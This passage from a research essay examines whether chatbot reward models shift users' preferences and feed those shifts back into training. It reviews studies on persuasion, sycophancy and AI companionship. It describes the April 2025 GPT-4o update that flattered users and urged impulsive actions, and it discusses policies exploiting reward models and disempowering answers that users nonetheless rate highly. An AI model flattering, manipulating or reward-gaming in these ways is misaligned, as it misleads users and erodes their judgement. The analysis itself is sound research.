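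Accuracy also might not have stayed at 70% without the chatbot. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each participant's choices from one session and tested it on later sessions, all within about two weeks. For the 153 people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both relatively unstable, errors increased with the number of questions since training. The increase was statistically significant in three of four tests, and smaller for other participants. The study had no deployed model to influence participants, so the increase is exogenous drift or noise. If a frozen reward model's accuracy would have fallen from 70% to 67% without deployment, a steady 70% after deployment would hide a 3-point gain from preferences moving towards the model.

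Drift might also raise accuracy. Many of the more consistent participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, giving more weight to those they already considered most important. Keswani and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected fatigue or better-formed views. If raters simplified their judgements in this way, a reward model that already relied on the same features would predict them more accurately.

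### A formula that stays fixed and a model that doesn't

The Black-Scholes formula has not changed since 1973, but developers refit reward models on new comparisons. Agreement between a model and people can therefore rise because the model has changed, even if people's preferences have not.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split a model's success into learning, where the model adapts to people, and steering, where people move towards the model. Call the reward model already in use $\phi$ and its refitted successor $\theta$. Let $E(\theta, D_\phi)$ be the successor's error rate on choices that people make while $\phi$ is still in use, and $E(\theta, D_\theta)$ its error rate after its own release. Then

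$$E(\theta, D_\theta) = E(\theta, D_\phi) + \big[E(\theta, D_\theta) - E(\theta, D_\phi)\big]$$

The equation is true by arithmetic, but it separates learning from steering. If $\phi$ is wrong on 34% of current choices and $\theta$ is wrong on 30% of the same choices, the 4-point difference is learning. If $\theta$'s error rate then falls to 26% after its release, the bracket is −4 points, which is steering. A developer who compared only the first and last figures would see accuracy rise from 66% to 74% and might credit all 8 points to changing users.

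The bracket is the frozen-model test in another notation. It assumes that only deployment changes people's choices, which is not true of real data. Researchers still have to rule out changes in the pairs, changes in the raters and exogenous drift.

This difference from finance is one of degree, because traders also adjusted the option-pricing formula to fit data. They constantly re-estimated volatility, which let the formula match almost any single option price, and MacKenzie adds that trading firms have since altered the model in many ways. But volatility is one number, while a reward model built from a language model can have billions of adjustable parameters, so it can fit far more varied data.

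The remedy is to keep the old copy and test it on the new choices. But freezing the parameters may not be enough for newer designs. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proposes a reward model that infers a person's current preferences from a few examples supplied with each request. Its predictions would change with the examples even if its parameters did not, so the test would have to freeze the examples too.

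### Prices on a sheet and answers on a screen

Chicago traders could compare the formula's price for an option with the market's, but chatbot users see only the policy's answers, never the preference model's scores.

A reward model can still influence users who have never heard of it, because it works through the policy, much as the option formula could work through a clerk's routine.

But because users cannot see the scores, they cannot do anything like spreading, in which traders acted on a gap they could see on a sheet. A user who prefers a plain paragraph has no figure showing that the reward model disagrees, and no reason to close the gap. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, consider the formula's clearest effect to be on how professionals talked. Implied volatility put every option on one scale, so traders began to speak of buying and selling volatility itself. Reward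 scores have not given chatbot users a shared vocabulary of this kind.

The policy also reflects the reward model's scoring imperfectly, because other stages of training shape it too. Suppose the reward model gives higher scores to responses with lists and neither rewards nor penalises cheerful opening lines, but the policy writes both. If users grow fond of both, their preferences move towards the policy's behaviour, but only their new liking for lists makes the reward model more accurate.

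Paid raters are closer to the traders, because developers give them written instructions about what counts as a good answer. If raters learn those instructions and the reward model reflects them, agreement could rise quickly. That increase would show that the raters had learned their job, but it would be little evidence of the public's preferences.

### Taste without a settlement date

When an option expires, its value is known regardless of what anyone believed, so a badly wrong formula would have cost its users money. But if everyone comes to prefer bulleted advice about sleep, no later event shows that they were wrong.

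Failed answers partly check the feedback loop, as when code doesn't run or travel directions lead to a closed road. These failures expose problems with an answer's content, but hardly ever with its tone or layout. Users can also leave, and a rival company can profit by offering them plainer answers, which is the nearest equivalent to arbitrage.

But a mistaken reward model can look better when users leave. If the groups that agree with it 80% and 60% of the time have 50 people each, and 29 people leave the second group, the model's accuracy among those who remain rises from 70% to about 74%. In finance, losses give traders a reason to correct a bad price, whereas dissatisfied users who leave remove evidence of the model's error.

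So it matters how far a false signal can shift people's taste when no payoff reveals that it is false. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested this with an online music market in which 12,207 people could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Each song was shown with its number of earlier downloads. After a starting period, in two separate copies of the market, the experimenters gave the most popular song the last place and the lowest count, the second most popular song the second-lowest count, and so on. Another group saw no counts, and its downloads showed which songs people preferred without the signal.

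For most songs, false popularity became partly real. But the very best songs recovered, and the inverted ranking did not sustain itself across the whole market. The false rankings also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and reduced total downloads. People who followed a false ranking to a bad song often downloaded nothing, which is a weak version of a loss at settlement.

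van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the data and put more weight on the recovery. The swap produced 24 pairs of songs with exchanged counts, and in 20 of them it favoured the song that people liked less. In every one of the 20, the weaker song's lead shrank. The original favourite started again from the bottom of the list, but among the later half of participants it beat the song that had taken its place by 75 downloads to 74 in one market and 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended before the process had finished, so the final rankings are unknown.

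A false lead sustains itself only if new people choose the favoured option at least as often as earlier people did. In van de Rijt's example, 15% of people would naturally choose option A, but by accident 95% of the early ones did. If the next group chooses A at a rate halfway between its natural 15% and the 95% it sees, 55% choose A. If the two groups are the same size, the overall share falls to 75%, so the following group sees a weaker signal in favour of A.

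How much people resist depends on how different the options are. Van de Rijt also reanalysed a wine tasting by Willer and colleagues, in which people tasted three samples of the same wine, one with vinegar added. They had seen fake ratings that put one clean sample first, the vinegar sample second and the other clean sample last. About 66% followed the ratings in ranking the top-rated clean sample above the other clean one, but only 17% ranked the vinegar sample above the bottom-rated clean one. A reward model might therefore shift people's preference between two good ways of explaining something more easily than it could make them enjoy an explanation they can't follow.

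In a new experiment, van de Rijt asked 5,068 participants to make seven choices between pairs of options, including wallpapers, pieces of music and environmental proposals. The less popular option in each pair began with a false lead of about 93%. The first hundred people picked it roughly half the time. In all seven cases, the lead eventually disappeared and the majority went to the option that people preferred without a signal.

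The result was different when van de Rijt showed each newcomer only the options that two earlier participants had picked. If both had picked the same option, the program automatically recorded it as the newcomer's choice. The inferior option locked in for two of the seven questions, on election candidates and environmental proposals. On the environmental question, 55% of choices went to the inferior option, compared with 31% in the control group. The four questions of pure taste did not lock in.

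Chatbot users are somewhere between these two conditions. They can ask for a plain paragraph or try another product, but by default they see only what the policy writes. The experiments give some reason to expect taste to recover when people regularly see alternatives, and less reason when they don't. This evidence is indirect because the experiments used popularity counts, which a chatbot doesn't normally show with its answers. They also recorded what successive people chose over a short period, and neither measured whether anyone's taste had changed a year later.

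### What carries over, and how a reward model could undermine itself

The distinction between using a model, having an effect and improving its fit applies to reward models too. MacKenzie's warning about before-and-after comparisons also applies, and refitting is another reason for caution. The argument that an arbitrary formula could not survive applies only where answers are tested by something besides taste. The best evidence from Chicago is a written instruction to trade on the quantity that later converged, and there is nothing comparable for ordinary users. The history of options therefore makes it conceivable, but not likely, that a reward model would be Barnesian, meaning that its use would improve its fit.

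Counterperformativity carries over more easily, because it doesn't need anything to pull people towards the scores. Portfolio insurance relied on share prices that its own sales disturbed. A reward model may similarly rely on lists being a sign of effort, which they were when people had to write them. Once every chatbot produces lists, they no longer show effort, and users may start to think less of them, much as some people have stopped using words that became associated with AI. The frozen model's accuracy on the original pairs would then fall, and it would fall further among heavy users than among similar people who had not used the chatbot. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's simpler example of a self-negating prediction, a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, so drivers take it and it fills up.

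*Controllable AI* distinguishes two ways a learned reward can fail. It can go stale as preferences drift, or a policy can exploit it by finding answers that score well but that people don't like, just as banks gamed credit ratings by finding risky loans that earned good grades. Exploitation would lower the frozen model's accuracy on the new policy's answers but leave it at 70% on the original pairs, because people's preferences have not changed. Staleness would lower its accuracy on the original pairs too, whether or not anyone had used the chatbot.

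A developer could also want a model's predictions to fail, as the Options Clearing Corporation did. For example, it could train a model to predict which persuasive but false answers will fool its raters, then use the predictions to choose practice examples for the raters. If the practice works, the raters stop falling for such answers and the model's predictions become less accurate, as the developer intended.

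## Can a deployed model change what people prefer?

A Barnesian reward model would pull people's choices towards its scores without anyone planning it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately tried to make people's choices fit an assumed choice model. To test for influence directly, other researchers give people an AI system to use and then measure their opinions, judgements or choices, usually after a few minutes and occasionally after a month.

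### Making choices fit a formula

In the vehicle-game experiments, participants first learned how many points everything on the board was worth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tried three ways of moving participants' choices towards one of two formulas. One formula favours the stretch of play that collected more points, and the other favours the stretch with fewer bad decisions.

The simplest method was to display the relevant number beside each stretch of play. A group of 39 people saw the points total, 43 saw a measure of how bad the decisions were, and a control group of 42 saw neither. Although nobody told them to use the numbers, both displays brought people's choices significantly closer to the matching formula. This was only a proof of concept, because a developer would already have to know people's values to calculate the numbers.

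Training people is more practical. Ten people learned to calculate the points total of a stretch, ten learned to calculate the quality of its decisions, and ten learned neither. The trained groups practised with feedback, then everyone compared 50 pairs. Again, both kinds of training had a significant effect.

The simplest method was to reword the question, with nine people in each group. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved choices slightly but significantly towards the points formula. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, neither the decision-making question nor a new one moved choices significantly towards the formula it was meant to favour. The new question instead moved them significantly towards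 the decisions formula.

They also tested whether the training would carry over to a new task. Groups of ten learned a formula in the vehicle game and then judged play in a spaceship game with different points. Only the habit of counting points carried over. People taught to judge decisions reported more trouble concentrating, so the lesson may have worn them out. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people already followed the decisions formula fairly closely. With groups this small, a nonsignificant result could still hide a modest effect.

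Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote that their approach "does not seek to alter the human's unobserved reward function". These results therefore concern changes in how people express their preferences, not changes in their values. They also involve no deployed chatbot, so they do not test the influence link.

### Opinions and judgements

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a writing assistant could change what people think. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without the assistant. The others saw text suggested by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which the researchers had set up to produce arguments either that social media is good or that it is bad. The session took about six minutes on average.

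In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people who wrote with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Researchers often express such effects as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. Here *d* was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. At *d* = 0.2, a random member of the affected group would score higher than a random member of the comparison group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

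Most participants didn't notice the slant. Even among people who probably disagreed with their assistant, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced. This makes it less likely that participants were just giving the answer the experimenters seemed to want. But they took the survey in the same sitting, so the experiment can't show whether the new opinions lasted. The researchers also chose a strong slant to see what such a tool could do.

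The effect occurs on more than one topic. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that attitudes shifted again in two further experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Theorists have used such results to support much stronger assumptions. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, built a mathematical model in which users' preferences drift towards whatever the AI produces, and they cite writing-assistant experiments as evidence. Someone the assistant persuaded might prefer a chatbot answer that praises social media, but Jakesch and colleagues did not ask anyone to compare answers. A shift in opinion on one question also doesn't imply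 a new taste in tone or formatting.

People can also pick up an AI's errors. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In one task, people judged whether an array of 12 faces was more sad or more happy overall. At first they had a slight bias, which disappeared with practice. Then, in each of 300 rounds, they gave an answer, saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the rounds when the AI's answer differed from theirs, and almost never when it matched.

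Earlier rounds made people more biased than they were at the start, even in the answers they had to give before seeing the AI's answer in each round. Simple deference could explain why people switched after seeing the AI's answer, but not why these first answers changed.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes a similar test in which people classified images of tissue samples in a simulated medical diagnosis, with recommendations from a fictitious AI that made systematic errors. When they later worked without the AI, they continued to make the same kind of error. Both experiments measured judgements that can be right or wrong, and learning to make a mistake, such as seeing sadness in a neutral crowd, is different from coming to like something new.

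The direction of the influence depends on the AI. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose character traits for men and women, first on their own and then with AI-written descriptions. Descriptions that followed gender stereotypes strengthened people's own stereotyping, and descriptions that went against stereotypes reversed it. The effects were very large, but the researchers measured them while the descriptions were available, so the results do not show a lasting change.

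Research on recommender systems comes closer to measuring taste. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues altered the predicted ratings that people saw before they rated items such as a television show. People gave higher ratings when they saw higher predictions, and the effect depended on how reliable they believed the system to be. As with the sheets of option prices in Chicago, the user sees the model's own number. A recommender that retrains on such ratings would look more accurate than it is. But people may have used the displayed number as a guide to the scale without enjoying the show any more. A chatbot also doesn't normally show its reward score.

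In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, pushes people further in the direction they already lean. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how to divide money between savings and shares. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes or had no chat before deciding.

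The chatbot in the study was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the study, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more supportive, the supporting share rose to 77% and the moderating effect disappeared, leaving the gap about as wide as with no chat.

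Conlon and Schwardmann think people were mainly learning from the chatbot. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary version improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Learning is another way choices can change while values stay the same. For example, a person who invests differently after learning something about shares may still want the same things as before.

### Weeks with the same AI

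Only a few experiments have lasted long enough for preferences to form or fade. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions and tried to build a relationship with the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday and rated each conversation on scales from 0 to 100.

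In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions somewhat less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones gradually more engaging. They found both kinds about equally helpful on average, and that did not change much over the month.

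But people's wish for an AI companion grew. At the end of the month, participants who used relationship-seeking versions scored 5.8 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship, after the researchers adjusted for their answers at the start. They also reported more sadness when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show it.

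In a parallel study, 1,506 people talked to one of the versions only once, and a month later the warm and cold groups did not differ detectably in their wish for AI companionship. In the month-long trial, warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, and letting the AI remember earlier conversations made no difference to how much people liked it. At the end of the trial, 44% of participants accepted an offer to say goodbye to their AI, but the warm versions received no more goodbyes on average than the cold ones.

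The two main results have opposite implications for a feedback loop. A reward model trained on ratings from first conversations would learn a strong preference for warmth. Its users would partly lose that preference after a few weeks, making the model less accurate, which is the counterperformative pattern. Kirk and colleagues similarly warn that short-term preferences overestimate people's long-term approval of warm AI. But a developer that instead recorded how many people wanted an AI companion would see demand rise after exposure. Whether the AI appears to strengthen or weaken a preference therefore depends on what the developer measures. Neither measure records a choice between answers, since each participant used only one version of the AI.

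In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a person about a recent emotional experience. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with an AI or a stranger. Among the 944 people analysed, 70% of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI for a future conversation, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger.

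Most of that 25-point gap came from people who became more willing to talk to a stranger, perhaps because strangers turned out to be less judgemental than they had expected. In the group that talked to an AI for five minutes, about 68% had already preferred an AI beforehand, and the share rose by only 2 points. In the group that talked to a stranger, it fell from 62% to 46%. Among people who had originally wanted a human, though, those who talked to the AI were more likely to choose an AI next time than those who talked to a stranger.

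Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues. They could choose both. Across all 981 people in the analysis, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

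| Conversation topic | Would choose an AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The non-personal group used the same chatbot for the same month but did not become keener to confide in it. This makes exogenous drift an unlikely explanation for the change in the other groups, because news about AI or general familiarity with it should have affected this group too. It also suggests that time with a chatbot doesn't shift people's preference for a particular use unless they use it that way.

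The analysis covers fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people the trial enrolled, and those who kept up a daily conversation may have been unusually receptive. The researchers also asked people for their preferences but did not record whom they actually turned to. People whose AI more often validated their feelings were more likely to prefer an AI afterwards, but this is a correlation, and people who were already growing attached to the AI may have shared more feelings for it to validate.

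*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 participants. Participants discussed personal dilemmas in 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, except for a control group that used no AI. People usually preferred to get advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (*d* = 0.19). The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the trial.

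This could mean that flattery changed how people choose an adviser, or more simply that the flattering chatbot was more pleasant to consult. The weekly question asked each person about the chatbot they had been using, so people would rate a more pleasant one closer to their friends even if their standards had not changed. The same problem arises when raters' choices change because the answers they compare have changed.

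One result without this problem is that people in the sycophantic group were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people in the neutral group (5.51 points compared with 5.70, *d* = 0.20), but they spent about as much time with other people. These two groups did not differ significantly on three of the trial's four main outcomes: how well people felt others understood them, how open they were to being wrong, and whether they rated themselves above average. The trial was also designed to bring out the effects of flattery, because the conversations were about situations in which uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

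### Choosing between AIs

The most direct test of the influence link would ask people who had used different AIs for some time to compare the same pairs of answers. None of these trials did this. Two experiments recorded which AI people chose, but only after brief contact.

In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, unlabeled and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A developer who collected these choices would learn that people like flattery. But everyone talked to all three AIs, and nobody chose both before and after a longer period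 of use, so the result describes a taste people already had and is not evidence that flattery creates a taste for more.

Conlon and Schwardmann found almost the opposite. After each chat, participants chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation, knowing that the researchers would carry out one of these choices for 1% of participants. They chose to keep the more sycophantic chatbot 1.5 percentage points less often than the ordinary one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable. The underlying model mattered more, since participants chose to keep the newer GPT-5.2 more often than the older GPT-4o, by 5.6 percentage points.

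The two experiments made different comparisons, which may explain their different results. Ibrahim and colleagues used a second step to remove praise and agreement from their neutral AI's replies. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, already about as flattering as commercial models, with a more flattering one. People may prefer some flattery to none without wanting more than they already get. Also, one experiment was about personal dilemmas, while the other was mostly about economic decisions.

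Kirk and colleagues found a similar limit for warmth. People liked the moderately relationship-seeking version best, and their wish for future companionship also peaked at a moderate level. So even where exposure to an AI increases demand for something, that demand does not have to grow without limit.

Other research has found flattery more appealing. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments published by Cheng and colleagues in 2026, in which sycophantic replies increased people's trust in an AI and their preference for it. The replies also made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this last effect was measured against an AI designed to avoid sycophancy, so it does not show how people would have behaved without any AI.

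Experience might also teach people to discount flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbots brought opposite-leaning people closer together among those who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less. They suggest that regular users expect a chatbot to agree with them, so they discount the agreement and focus on the information. If so, exposure would weaken the influence of flattery over time. But people choose how much to use AI, so the frequent users may have been different from the start.

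## Do changed preferences reach the next model's training data?

A change in someone's taste can affect the next model only if the developer collects some trace of it, such as a rating, and trains on that. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). If one in a thousand of them rated one answer each week, OpenAI would receive 1.2 million ratings a week. Developers disclose what they may collect and some of what they train on, but almost nothing about how much each kind of data affects the model.

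### Paid raters

Developers set up paid comparisons specifically to bring human preferences into training, and they still use them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of workers the company hires through outside platforms. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models. A typical contract runs for six weeks, with a new batch of comparisons each week, and the developer hopes its model will improve by the fourth or fifth week.

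A developer that buys comparisons in 2026 gets the current judgements of raters, many of whom presumably use chatbots themselves. But raters also follow long written instructions. A rater who has grown fond of lists should still choose the brief answer if the instructions say to reward brevity. Personal taste has the most influence where the instructions are vague.

Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much training data comes through this route. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgements used to train the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

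### Rating buttons and chat logs

Lambert argued in Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream* that ordinary users supply far more data than paid raters, but of lower quality. Users give feedback most directly through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on people's ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. It doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in.

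Anthropic trains on consumers' chats only if they allow it, apart from special cases such as safety reviews. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may also train on conversations that users rate, which it stores for up to five years without the user's name. A developer that trained on five years of ratings at once would average old preferences with new ones, so a recent change would only partly reach the next model.

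These policies describe what the companies may do. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text generated by other models) as training data. It doesn't mention users' chats or ratings, although Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists both among the data the company may use.

OpenAI is more specific about its latest generation, because it has completed a standard European Union form on training data. The European Commission designed the form to cover user data and synthetic data, with less detail for some sources to protect trade secrets. In *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it did not train the model on people's interactions with that model, but did train it on interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Astra was not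 yet on the market, so those interactions would mostly be conversations with its predecessors.

Astra's newest training data dates from 6 August 2026, and the model went on sale in Europe on 3 September. A conversation could therefore reach the next model in as little as four weeks, though OpenAI doesn't say which data was that recent. Google also lists user chats with its Gemini apps in its form for Gemma 4, a family of open models.

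None of the three companies explains in these documents whether it uses chats as text for a new model to imitate or as evidence of what users liked. A model trained to imitate the text picks up the old model's style, whether or not users liked it. Evidence of preference is harder to get because most people never rate an answer.

Researchers have tried to infer preferences from what people do after a chatbot answers them. *WildReward* (2026) describes training a reward model on users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges, an AI model sorted the follow-ups into positive, negative and neutral. About 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. Some complaints were also misleading, such as those from users angry about a correct refusal.

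*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes that users take actions such as copying an answer only if they like the answer and also bother to act. Suppose 60% of users like an answer and 20% of those copy it, so 12% of all users copy it. If the developer then makes the copy button easier to reach and 25% of the users who like the answer press it, the overall copy rate rises to 15%. A developer still assuming the old 20% would conclude that 75% of users now like the answer, when the true figure is still 60%.

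### Public comparison sites and the web

On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare answers from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. A developer could train on these votes, or use the site's rankings to decide which version of a model to release. OpenAI's form for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 don't name Arena, but both refer to public datasets in terms broad enough to cover a collection of votes. These documents don't show whether either company uses Arena's votes or rankings in these ways.

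Web pages are a less obvious route. OpenAI's crawler gathered pages for Astra from about March 2013 to May 2026, and ChatGPT was available for the last three and a half years of that period. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company's public web data may include forums, blogs and posts. People write some of these with a chatbot's help. Someone might ask a chatbot for a restaurant review, receive five bullet points and post them unchanged. A later model trained on that page would learn to associate restaurant reviews with bullet points.

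The post is weak evidence of taste, because its author may have liked the bullet points or just not bothered to remove them. It also affects the new model at an earlier stage than a rating would, by changing what the base model learns as typical writing before anyone compares its answers. Neither company's document estimates how much of the company's web data AI wrote.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

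OpenAI has described one case in which user ratings probably helped make a released model worse. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a person from earlier conversations).

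The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI gave its early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

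A calculation shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and ratings have 20%, the frank answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. At 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

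OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the update's sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", and some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results, and it released the update.

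Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use, so the kind of approval that had pushed the model towards flattery also counted in favour of releasing it. A trial like this can let users' tastes influence the next model even if none of their ratings enter its training data, because the developer keeps the version users prefer.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback from users and others had shown that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

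OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the ways it normally teaches its models, so ratings may have had some influence before April. In its second account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let personality problems block a launch, even when user trials look good.

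The episode is good evidence for the return link, since users' ratings entered training and the model shifted toward behavior that users tend to reward. The ratings' contribution to that shift is unknown, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same update trained without them.

The faulty version of ChatGPT is not evidence that earlier versions had changed users' tastes, because nobody measured whether using them had made people fonder of agreement. People may have liked it all along. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, more than half of participants preferred the sycophantic AI after only a brief conversation with each of three AIs. The faulty version was in full use for only a few days, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it later trained on users' ratings of that version.

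### What Claude users approve of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of conversations with what they call disempowerment potential. This is the risk that a conversation will lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. For example, Claude might agree that a user's colleagues are conspiring against them, call a partner "toxic", or write every message the user sends to a romantic interest.

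The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 classify the conversations. Among 1.5 million from one week in December 2025, the most common severe risk was the potential for false beliefs, which occurred in about 1 in 1,300. To study approval, they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe potential were more likely to get a thumbs-up than the average conversation.

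The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs or acted against their values, often because they had sent a message Claude had drafted and regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. A rating given before the user sends a message can't reflect later regret, and users who never discover that a belief is false have no reason to regret adopting it.

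Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns across subject areas, so topic doesn't explain the higher ratings. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. People who come for reassurance may also be easier to please, which would raise the ratings.

Risky conversations also became more common in the rated sample during the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A feedback loop could produce this trend, but so could a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes, the complaints disappear and the risky share rises from 2% to 3.3%, with no change in anyone's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility and add that users may have become more comfortable discussing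 personal problems. The rise began around the time Anthropic released two new models but unfolded over months, so they doubt that the releases alone explain it.

They also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 conversations that might lead a chatbot to give such answers, and kept the 360 most likely to do so as prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and the reward model selected the highest-scoring response from groups of increasing size. This is called best-of-N sampling, and larger groups give the reward model's scores more influence over the result. If the reward model favoured disempowering answers, they should have become more common among the selected responses as the groups grew.

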